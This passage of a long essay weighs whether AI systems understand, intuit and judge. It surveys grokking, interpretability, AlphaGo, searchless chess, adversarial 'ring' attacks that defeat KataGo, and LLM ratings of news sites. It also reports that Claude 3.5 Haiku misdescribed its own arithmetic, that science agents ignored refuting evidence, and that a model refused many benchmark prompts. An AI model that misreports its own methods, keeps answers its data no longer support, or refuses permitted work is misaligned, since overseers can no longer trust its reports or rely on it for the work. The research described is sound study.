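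That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. o1-preview still solved about three-quarters of the altered problems, and an error does not prove that no reasoning took place. Some people would probably also assume that the small kiwis were mentioned for a reason. The researchers wrote that a change of names would not confuse a pupil who really understood mathematics, but they did not measure this. They also conceded that the smaller declines from changing only names and numbers would not be statistically significant under another group's assumptions. The declines caused by irrelevant remarks are much larger.

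Newer models lose less on related tests. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 at medium effort scored 1.3 percentage points lower on the Apple templates than on the original problems. It lost 3.8 points on GSM-Plus, which includes variations with irrelevant details. The researchers then rewrote the stories but kept the numbers and answers, so that a spreading plague might become a spreading rumour. On rewritten GSM-Plus problems, GPT-5 lost 9.1 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 11.5. Part of this loss arose because the researchers discarded many problems that seemed easy for three older models.

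Results on harder problems are similar. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by about half for two smaller open models. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, but it refused to process most of the prompts that manipulated symbols, which doesn't show that it was unable to solve them.

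We can't tell from these scores why newer models do better. They may have learned to work out what a problem requires, or they may have been trained on more kinds of distraction. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) found that training on problems with irrelevant details made models better at ignoring them. But models trained on problems of two to seven steps did much worse on longer ones. Examining a system's internal workings helps determine whether it has found a general method.

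### A network that learned to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this with a small network trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Their clock had 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 is 37 (150 − 113). They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

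An epoch is one pass through the training data. The network developed in three phases:

1. Up to about epoch 1,400, it memorised the training pairs. It got these right but did badly on pairs it had not seen.
2. From about epoch 1,400 to 9,400, it built a general method alongside the memorised answers. Its test results hardly changed.
3. From about epoch 9,400 to 14,000, it lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%.

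Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Nanda and colleagues found that the method had been developing for thousands of epochs before the jump, even though the jump looks sudden from outside. They showed this by removing the parts of the network's output that the final method depends on. Early in training, this made little difference to the answers for the training pairs. During the second phase, it made those answers increasingly worse, so the network was already relying on the new method before its test results improved.

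The method treats addition as rotation. It places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, using cosines and sines. The network does this with five different spacings of the numbers, set by k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each k, a step of 1 is a turn of 360° × k / 113. With k = 14, a step is about 44.6°, and the sum 100 + 50 goes as follows:

1. Convert each number to an angle. For 100, this is 4,460.2°, or 140.2° after 12 full turns. For 50, it is 2,230.1°, or 70.1° after six full turns. The network represents 100 by its cosine and sine, −0.768 and 0.640, and 50 by 0.341 and 0.940.
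2. Combine them with the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. This gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940), or about −0.86. The matching identity, sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B, gives about −0.50. These are the cosine and sine of 210.3°, the sum of the two angles.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 210.3°. The number 37 is at exactly this angle, so it scores 1, the maximum.
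4. Repeat with the other four spacings and add the scores.

The last step matters because a single circle can give a wrong answer almost the same score as the correct one. With k = 14, the number 45 is only 3.2° from the correct angle and scores 0.998. With k = 35, it is almost on the opposite side of the circle and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer, 37, gets a total of 5 and 45 gets about 1.4.

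Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five improved them. Replacing most of its neurons with the formulas they were supposed to be computing left its accuracy unchanged.

This is a problem for the argument that a system must be a parrot because its training only rewards correct outputs. With the same task and data throughout, the network went from something like a small look-up table to a correct procedure for all 12,769 pairs. The training did need a penalty on large parameters (weight decay) or something similar, without which the network kept its memorised answers and never generalised.

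The result has limits, since the network was tiny, the task was artificial, and working out the method took a lot of manual effort. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit, so other networks may solve the same problem differently. This network has the right procedure but cannot use it to count change or set an alarm, whereas a person who understands addition also knows when to use it.

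### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A system may not be using a correct procedure, even when its predictions are almost perfect. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the shape of planetary orbits well enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a law of gravitation that also solves problems Kepler's descriptions cannot. Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

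They trained it on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999, meaning that it accounted for over 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the force on a planet, which in Newton's law is:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A network that already represented masses and distances should have needed few examples to learn to predict forces, but this one predicted them badly. Vafa and colleagues searched for the formulas that best described its predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance. A simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every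 time.

A light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same path around a much heavier sun, so the orbits in the training data contain almost no information about a planet's mass, and one could object that the network had no chance to learn it. Vafa and colleagues partly answered this objection by training another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses do affect the paths. That network also failed to find the law.

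In a smaller test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the positions of a planet and ten known values of the force. Most of their predictions were poor. But the prompt did not identify the values as forces, and many people who know Newton's law would not have recognised them either. The test therefore measures the ability to recognise when a law applies more than knowledge of the law itself.

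Vafa and colleagues also studied networks trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had recovered the position of the pieces from such networks using probes, simple programs trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. This suggests that the networks have a model of the board, but a probe can read a fact that the network doesn't use. Vafa and colleagues instead trained each network on small new tasks that depended only on the position, then checked whether it treated identical positions alike and different ones differently.

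The networks did poorly on this test, although their moves were nearly always legal. They tended to confuse positions that allowed the same next moves, which had not mattered for the original task. In a separate test, however, a network that had trained on Othello games learned to tell which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one. Its model of the board was incomplete but still useful for a task that had not been part of its original training.

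### Inside language models

Language models seem to contain both general procedures and narrow rules. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the one, which did not match the procedure it had used.

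The same study found that the model plans ahead when writing rhyming verse. Before it began a line that would end in "rabbit", it already represented that word internally. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line with a different ending. A model that predicts one token at a time can therefore still prepare for words further ahead.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, return to the kiwi problem from the inside. They studied Llama-3.3-70B, which processes its input through 80 layers of calculation. One of their problems concerns Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. Just before the model answers, its internal activity changes in four stages:

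1. By layer 22, details such as "Janet" and "ducks" are no longer readable, but information about the operations is.
2. By layer 36, the model has a plan, which is to subtract twice and then multiply.
3. By layer 40, the numbers are in place, giving (16 − 3 − 4) × 2.
4. By layer 80, the answer, 18, is readable.

Probes could not detect the plan itself, because the same sum can be written in many ways. Qu and Gomes found the plan by copying internal activity from one problem into another that needed an extra step, then checking whether the model stopped too early.

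An irrelevant remark mainly disrupted the planning stage. Some of the components that carry information between words used the remark and pushed the model towards the wrong operations, while others counteracted this. Strengthening the second group corrected about half of the failures without retraining. This is hard to reconcile with Mirzadeh and colleagues' view that such errors show that models are not reasoning. Llama had a procedure with a weak step, much as a pupil may know how to solve a problem but be distracted by an odd detail.

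Memory still plays a part. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) identified a pattern of internal activity linked to reasoning. Suppressing this pattern reduced four models' performance more on the Apple versions of the problems than on the originals, probably because the models had partly memorised the originals. Vafa and colleagues also cite research from 2024 that described a language model's arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of small rules rather than a single method. Generalising from any one of these findings to everything a model does would be a mistake.

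### Which regularity, and how far it holds

A system can reach an understanding by finding the right pattern, so "Does it understand, or does it only find patterns?" is a poor question. It is more useful to ask which regularity the system has learned and how far that regularity holds outside the training data. The ruler rule fails at another clinic. The orbit predictor can predict orbits in new solar systems but not forces. The addition network works for every pair of numbers on its clock but for no other inputs.

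Outsiders can test this without examining the system's internals. They can change an irrelevant detail, for example by cropping the ruler out of the photograph, and check that the answer stays the same. They also need to change a relevant one. If the man in the kiwi problem gives five kiwis away, the answer should fall by five, and a model that had only learned to ignore remarks about five kiwis would get this wrong. A harder test is to ask a new kind of question about the same subject, as Vafa and colleagues did with forces.

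Pearl's concern with causes matters here because causal regularities tend to hold more widely than other regularities. A melanoma's appearance depends on how the cancer grows, which does not change from clinic to clinic, whereas the use of rulers depends on local habit. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) also links causal learning to generalisation beyond the training data. A sceptic is therefore right to ask whether a system has found causes, but wrong to assume that it has not just because of the way it learned.

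Whether a system has experiences or cares about the result does not predict which of its answers will be wrong. Some sceptics say that without these even a perfect procedure would not be understanding. They may be right, but their claim is about what kind of mind the system has, if any. A high score does not prove that a system has a general method, though enthusiasts sometimes treat it as proof. Even superhuman Go programs have lost to opponents who played in unusual ways.

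How far a regularity needs to hold depends on the use. An astronomer who wants only the positions of planets can rely on the orbit predictor even though it lacks Newton's law. A doctor needs a skin-cancer system to keep working when the camera, the clinic and the patients change, and can test it under those changes in advance. Testing a system is much harder for decisions where nobody knows beforehand how the next case will differ from the last.

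## Intuition

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how they knew, the nurses could not explain at first. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives this as an example of skilled intuition, in which an expert reaches an accurate conclusion quickly and without explicit reasoning. People often say that machines lack intuition. Two influential accounts of what intuition is disagree about whether a pattern-finding system can have it.

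### Recognition or involvement

Herbert Simon, one of the creators of the General Problem Solver, wrote in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992) that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, much as a good index leads a reader to the right page of an encyclopedia, and that information provides the answer. We recognise a friend without knowing which features of her face we used, and a doctor can recognise a disease in the same way. Simon modelled this with if-then rules called productions. For example, if certain symptoms are present, the diagnosis comes to mind.

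Much of the evidence came from chess. Simon and William Chase estimated that a master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. A master who plays many weaker opponents at once hardly looks ahead, yet Simon thought this rapid play was only a little weaker than tournament play. If he was right, a system that stores enough patterns and links them to good responses has intuition.

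The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, disagreed. In their book *Mind over Machine* (1986), they described five stages in learning a skill such as driving:

1. A novice follows rules that ignore the situation, such as changing gear at a set speed.
2. An advanced beginner also uses cues learned from experience, such as the sound of the engine.
3. A competent driver chooses a goal and a plan, and feels responsible for the result.
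4. A proficient driver immediately senses what matters, for example that she is taking a bend too fast, but still has to think about what to do.
5. An expert also knows what to do without thinking about it.

In this account, emotional involvement makes people learn from their successes and failures instead of just applying rules. Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1970s that people need their bodies and concerns to sense what is relevant. The Dreyfus brothers concluded that a program following rules might become competent but could never become an expert.

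They tested the role of conscious thought by asking Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, to add numbers he heard about once a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that good chess moves do not require much deliberate analysis, but the result doesn't favour either account, because recognition would also leave a player's attention free for the addition.

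### Whether the argument applies to neural networks

The Dreyfuses' objection to rules about chess or driving does not apply to a neural network that learns to play chess, because nobody gives it a rule such as "attack an exposed king". The computer running the network does follow instructions, but these only specify how to multiply and add numbers. The Dreyfuses themselves considered networks more promising than programs built from rules about chess or driving.

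Their point about bodies and concerns could still apply. In a 1988 essay, they argued that a network can generalise from its examples in many ways, and that it might need a human-like body, needs and emotions to generalise as people do. If they were right, a network without these might never reach expert level, or might reach it but still make mistakes that no human expert would. Chess and Go are good tests of both possibilities.

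### AlphaGo and move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. They try to surround territory, and they capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. A typical position allows about 250 moves, so no program can check every line of play. The AlphaGo of 2016 reduced the problem with three components:

1. The policy network takes a position and gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions, and then improved it through games against itself.
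2. The value network takes a position and estimates the chance of winning from it.
3. The search tries out promising moves and the likely replies, uses the value network to help judge the positions they lead to, and spends more time on the lines that look best.

Given a familiar kind of position, the policy network produces a few plausible moves in one pass, before any search begins. This is very close to what Simon meant by recognition. Even without search, the network won 85% of its games against Pachi, one of the strongest free Go programs at the time.

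The whole arrangement also resembles Klein and his colleagues' description of how fire commanders make decisions. A commander usually thinks of a single plausible plan, imagines carrying it out, and changes it only if he finds a problem.

AlphaGo's most famous move was move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge, where convention favoured the third or fourth. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) notes that people still discuss the move as an example of knowledge unique to machines.

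AlphaGo's move 37, which many people consider a flash of machine intuition, took both intuition and a lot of calculation. The policy network's initial estimate counted against the move. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo put the chance that a human would play there at about one in 10,000. The search chose it anyway because a network evaluated the resulting positions favorably. Intuition played a part because the network made those evaluations quickly. The move also shows that AlphaGo was not just copying its human examples.

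Two games later, Lee played a surprising move of his own, and AlphaGo replied badly. Hassabis said afterwards that the value network still estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% just after the mistake, and that the estimate fell sharply only about eight moves later. Lee won the game, his only win in the five-game match.

### Grandmaster chess without search

AlphaGo's match play combined recognition with search, so its results do not show how far recognition alone can go. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took ten million games people had played on the website Lichess and used Stockfish, a very strong chess program that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a network to predict these 15 billion estimates. The network rates every legal move and plays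 the highest-rated one, without searching through the opponent's possible replies.

Against people, it reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in blitz (games of a few minutes), which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches a position that wasn't in the training data. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.3% of their starting positions had appeared in training.

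Three facts qualify this result. First, blitz gives human players little time to calculate, so they were also relying heavily on intuition. Second, the network's rating against other programs was only 2299. This may be partly because programs punish small tactical mistakes more severely, but ratings from the two groups may also not be comparable. Third, the network was bad at finishing games it had almost won. When it gave several moves a nearly 100% chance of winning, it could switch between plans and drift into a draw. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose among the top five moves when all of them looked certain to win. The network still reached these positions without search.

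Other networks support the main result. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a network from the Leela Chess Zero project that also plays at grandmaster level without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that can recognise a fortress, a position where the weaker side is safe because the opponent cannot break in.

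Search still helps a great deal. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs, an older Leela network scored 2292 when it simply played its preferred move and 2858 with a modest amount of search. Under the standard formula for chess ratings, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With a rating difference of 566 points, the version with search should take about 96% of the game points against the version without it. This program was much weaker when it played on intuition alone.

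Even so, these networks reached expert level without having a body or caring about the result. A defender of the Dreyfuses could reply that expertise includes feeling involved, but that would be a claim about experience rather than about how well or how quickly someone can play. The Dreyfuses' prediction about strange mistakes is harder to dismiss.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

If a network's intuition consists of patterns, people might be able to learn them. Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which taught itself chess without any human games. They proceeded as follows:

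1. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that went with particular plans.
2. They kept only patterns that were useful for teaching another network and contained information that did not appear in human games.
3. They turned each pattern into a set of puzzles, with AlphaZero's own moves as the solutions.
4. They gave some of the puzzles to four top grandmasters, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and then tested them on new puzzles.

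All four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after seeing the examples. In one position, most strong players would capture a pawn with a rook and continue their attack on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to prepare to regroup on the other side. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn to expect certain ideas in certain positions, while AlphaZero, which never learned these expectations, combines ideas more freely.

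The study had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to this type of puzzle. Still, it suggests that a network can recognise useful patterns that the best human players have missed. The grandmasters learned these patterns from examples, without being told a rule, much as they would have learned other patterns. But Schut and colleagues drew on AlphaZero's search as well as its network, so the patterns did not come from intuition alone.

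### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman, known for his research on errors of intuition, and Klein, known for his research on its successes, expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough that cues reliably indicate what is happening or will happen. People must also have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. A wrong intuition can feel just like a right one, so confidence is a poor substitute for checking these conditions.

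Board games meet both conditions. Their rules never change, and every game has a clear result. Programs can also practise far more than people. The version of AlphaZero that Ruoss and colleagues tested had trained on 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

Medical images come fairly close. Diseases change the body in regular ways, but doctors do not always get good feedback. A radiologist who calls a scan clear may never hear that the patient fell ill two years later. A network can train on scans with confirmed diagnoses, so it gets feedback on every one. But some of the regularities it learns may exist only at one hospital, such as the rulers photographed beside malignant skin lesions.

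Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein mention an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true.

One-off political decisions, such as whether to go to war, usually meet neither condition. There are few similar cases to learn from, nobody can replay the decision, and its effects emerge over years, mixed with the effects of other events. Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment, which they consider too complex to forecast that far ahead. If so, training a network on the same history would not solve the problem. A politician may still have good intuitions about parts of a decision,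 such as which colleagues will rebel in a vote, because those situations come up often.

### How superhuman Go programs lost

Since Go meets both conditions so well, the best Go programs should have very reliable intuition. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training a program to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. Their attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns.

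The attacker found a simple strategy, which is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surround the ring from outside and capture it. In most of the games KataGo lost this way, its estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture. The attacker was not good at Go in general, since it lost to human amateurs.

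People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won when the bot started with nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. This stopped the original attacker, but after further training a new version of the attacker could win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In the table below, "visits" are roughly the number of positions the defending program examines before each move. KataGo is superhuman with only about 64. The first four rows come from Wang and colleagues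 and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defending program | Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | No search | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice on positions from newer attacks as well | 65,536 | 56% |
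| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| New Go program | A different type of network, a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the program from the nine-round experiment in 81% of games when the program used 512 visits, but in only 4% when it used 4,096. But no defence stopped every attack, and one attacker used a trick that did not involve rings. These results cover versions of KataGo up to May 2024, so later versions may be safer.

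More search reduced the losses but did not prevent them, even at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move. The network guides the search by suggesting which moves to examine and evaluating the resulting positions. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search may spend little time on the moves that would capture it.

### Outside familiar positions

KataGo practiced an enormous amount, but only against versions of itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this is the problem. Two copies of the same program seldom expose each other's blind spots, so the network could learn to judge whether a group is safe in a way that works in ordinary games but fails for rings. Kahneman and Klein's practice condition therefore has to hold for the particular kind of case, not just for the game as a whole. They make a similar point about experienced firefighters, whose intuition may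 fail in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding.

Lack of practice cannot be the whole explanation, because KataGo still lost after practising on rings. The new attacks used rings of a different size or with different stones inside. A person would barely notice these differences, but the network's defence did not reliably work against the new rings. It seems to have learned about particular kinds of ring without learning the general idea that a ring can run out of space like any other group. The Dreyfuses predicted this sort of mistake, in which a network generalises differently from people. The mistake doesn't show that the network fails because it lacks a body, and better training methods might fix it.

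Human experts also do worse outside familiar situations. Chase and Simon found that chess masters were far better than beginners at remembering positions from real games, but had little or no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Kahneman and Klein add that professionals can be skilled at one part of their work and overconfident about another. For example, a financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but bad at judging whether its shares are cheap. KataGo makes a similar error when it estimates a high chance of winning just before it loses its ring.

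The comparison slightly favors people over KataGo, because nobody can play millions of games against a copy of a grandmaster who never learns from losing. If someone could, they might find strange weaknesses in people too.

But people recover from this kind of mistake much more easily. Tseng and colleagues note that it is easy to tell novice players how to defend against the ring attack, whereas KataGo kept losing to variations of it after extensive retraining. Good experts can also notice when a case is odd. Some physicians realise that a patient's symptoms do not fit any familiar disease, stop trusting their first impression and look for another diagnosis. Experts do not always manage this, but KataGo's estimates gave no such warning in most of the games it lost to the ring attack.

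Narrow systems can therefore have intuition in Simon's sense, and in some games it is better than any person's. It becomes unreliable in kinds of positions their training did not cover, and their confidence may not drop when this happens. It is also limited to the question they were trained on. A teacher playing Go with a discouraged pupil might choose a weaker move so that the pupil can find a good reply. AlphaGo's networks cannot identify when this would be a good idea, because they learned only to estimate which moves a strong player would make and who would win.

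## Judgment

Decisions that no rule or metric settles call for judgment. For example, a Go teacher might choose a weaker move because she has decided that her pupil's confidence matters more than the game. Neither the rules of Go nor any score can determine whether she is right. Judgment of this kind is a large part of what courts, hospitals and laboratories pay people for. Economists often use the word more narrowly, to mean working out how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

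### Kant's regress of rules

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant argued that rules can never fully replace judgment:

1. A rule is useless to someone who cannot recognise which cases it covers.
2. A second rule might explain how to recognise them.
3. But she then has to recognise which cases the second rule covers.
4. A third rule would raise the same problem, and so on without end. At some point, she has to apply a rule without another rule to guide her.

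Kant thought people could sharpen their judgment with practice and examples but could not learn it from instructions. He observed that a doctor or a judge may know the rules well enough to teach them and still apply them badly.

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles or toy cars. The council could define a vehicle as "anything with wheels that carries a person", but would then have to decide about wheelchairs. Lon Fuller replied with a harder case, in which local people want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, so someone has to ask what the ban is for instead of looking for a better definition.

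A neural network trained on thousands of past decisions about the park would decide a new case without consulting a definition or rules for applying one. Its arithmetic follows rules, but none of those rules is about parks or vehicles. The regress stops in the network, as it does in a person, so Kant's argument gives no reason to think that a learning machine cannot judge. Training even resembles the practice with examples that Kant recommended.

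The verdict can still be wrong after the regress stops. If nobody has ever asked to install a memorial, past decisions don't settle whether the truck is more like a parked vehicle or a statue. The network's answer will depend on which resemblance its training happened to emphasize.

A system trained by reinforcement learning still depends on people, who choose what to score if they don't supply the verdicts themselves. AlphaZero learned chess without copying human games, but people had given it a rule for who wins. There is no such rule for a park. A developer could reward the network for attracting visitors and preventing accidents, but she would first have to judge that this is what the park is for. If the network banned running to prevent falls, she would have to judge again.

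People inherit verdicts too. A new judge learns from precedents, and most of us learned from our parents what counts as rude. But a good judge can also recognise that a precedent was a mistake or does not fit the case before her. A machine with judgment would need to do the same.

### Rating news sites from their names

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, studied a task where it is easy to suspect that a model's verdicts are inherited from others. They asked six language models to rate 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable, giving them the text of each homepage but no definition of reliability. They compared the ratings with those of NewsGuard, an organisation whose experts rate sites on factual accuracy, editorial standards and transparency.

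The models flagged between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites. GPT-4o mini misclassified 32% of these as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick misclassified 35%. The errors fell more often on right-leaning outlets. Loru and colleagues attribute this to associations in the training data, where extremist language and misinformation often appear together, and not to a partisan preference.

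They then gave the models only each site's web address. F1 scores, which measure how well a system finds the right cases while avoiding false alarms (1 is perfect), fell from 0.86 to 0.78 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 0.79 to 0.77 for GPT-4o mini. Most of the models' success evidently didn't depend on reading the page. Loru and colleagues use "epistemia" to mean the illusion of knowledge that arises when a plausible answer replaces checking.

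Relying on reputation can be good judgment. A librarian knows which newspapers to trust before she opens today's edition. Ordinary readers also did worse than the models in a smaller experiment with Italian sites, where 50 people and a set of Gemini agents followed the same procedure. They chose and ranked five criteria, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. The people's verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's. The agents rejected every unreliable site, but also many reliable ones. People paid more attention to tone and writing style, while the agents gave more weight to whether a site disclosed its owners, as professional fact-checkers do.

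A verdict inherited from experts can therefore be better than a layperson's own. But it can mislead when a source's reputation no longer matches its content. If a new owner filled a respected local paper with invented stories, its name would still suggest that it was reliable. Only a system that gave more weight to the stories would rate it correctly. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle such cases better.

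### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers can decide but cannot choose. Deciding is calculation, so a program can work out the best option if it is given an aim and a way to measure it. Choosing requires judgment because it involves comparing things that have no common measure.

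A hospital can calculate which of two scanners will examine more patients per dollar, but it has to choose whether to spend the money on a scanner or on better care for the dying. An economist could convert the benefits of both into years of healthy life and compare the totals, but someone would still have to choose that measure over others, such as relief from pain or fairness to patients who cannot be cured.

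Weizenbaum's conclusion was partly moral. He thought computers should not do some tasks even if they could, including judging in court. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, expecting the answer "nothing". Weizenbaum replied that a computer might sometimes reach the correct verdict, but always on grounds that no human being should accept, because it does not share human concerns. Better performance would not answer this objection, because a defendant could raise it even against a machine that was right more often than any judge.

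His claim about ability is weaker, because he assumes that a program can only add up quantities that people have told it to measure. A language model can raise considerations for both the scanner and the care of the dying and recommend one of them, even though no programmer wrote a formula for comparing them. People can investigate separately whether its recommendation is any good.

### Reckoning and judgment

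The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar line in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He used "reckoning" for calculation and classification of the kind computers do, including deep learning. Judgment, in his sense, is dispassionate deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. His conditions for it include the following:

- The system has to be concerned with things in the world, beyond its own representations of them.
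- It has to distinguish how things appear from how they are.
- It has to hold its representations answerable to the world. If the two conflict, it must treat the representation as the thing that needs correcting.
- It has to care whether it gets things right. Smith took this point from the philosopher John Haugeland, who complained that computers don't "give a damn".

A walker whose map shows a bridge where there is only a river corrects the map and looks for another crossing, because she wants to get across. A system that had only ever seen maps could notice that two of them disagreed, but it could not compare either with the river.

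This was a reasonable description of most AI in 2019. An image classifier sorted pictures into categories that people had supplied, and it could not detect that a category was badly drawn. Smith doubted that deep learning would lead to judgment, but he did not tie judgment to human biology. His account of what 2019 systems lacked does not show that machines can never judge, because it gives no argument that no form of training could make a system correct its representations against the world.

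Some systems now have the contact with the world that Smith's examples lacked. An agent, which is a language model in a harness that lets it act over many steps, can run an experiment and read the result. Caring is hard to test, and if it means a felt concern, it may always be impossible to tell from behaviour whether a machine has it. Answerability to the world is easier to test, because an agent that has it should change its hypothesis when the result contradicts it.

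### Agents that keep a refuted hypothesis

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in more than 25,000 runs of agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. In one task, the agent must identify the metals dissolved in a liquid. It can add chemicals, heat the liquid or test the colour of a flame, but it has only a small sample. An agent that suspects silver might add chloride. If no white solid forms, it should drop the idea.

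The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, changes of belief and so on. On 25 runs that people also labelled, the model agreed with them about 96% of the time. The results were:

- In 68% of runs, the agent ignored evidence it had gathered.
- In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without designing any test of it.
- In 71%, it never updated a belief.
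- In 26%, it revised a belief because the evidence refuted it.

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* quotes N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, as saying that even when the evidence is clear, the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan".

These percentages make the agents look somewhat worse than they were. A run counts towards the 68% if the agent ignored even one result. The rate was highest, at 82%, in routine procedures such as setting up a simulation, and lowest, at 60%, in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. The 26% is a share of all runs, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent. The study also did not test human chemists on the same tasks, and people are also known to hold on to their theories despite contrary evidence.

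Newer agents have a similar weakness, though. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 by editing the biological data they had to analyse. Irrelevant edits, such as shuffling the order of cells and genes, rightly changed the answers no more often than running the agent again. But when the researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer, the agents noticed the loss and often gave that answer anyway, earning 77% of the benchmark's credit. Even reversing the evidence often did not change the answer. A biologist who knew the answer from the literature might also stand by it, but she should report that these data no longer support it.

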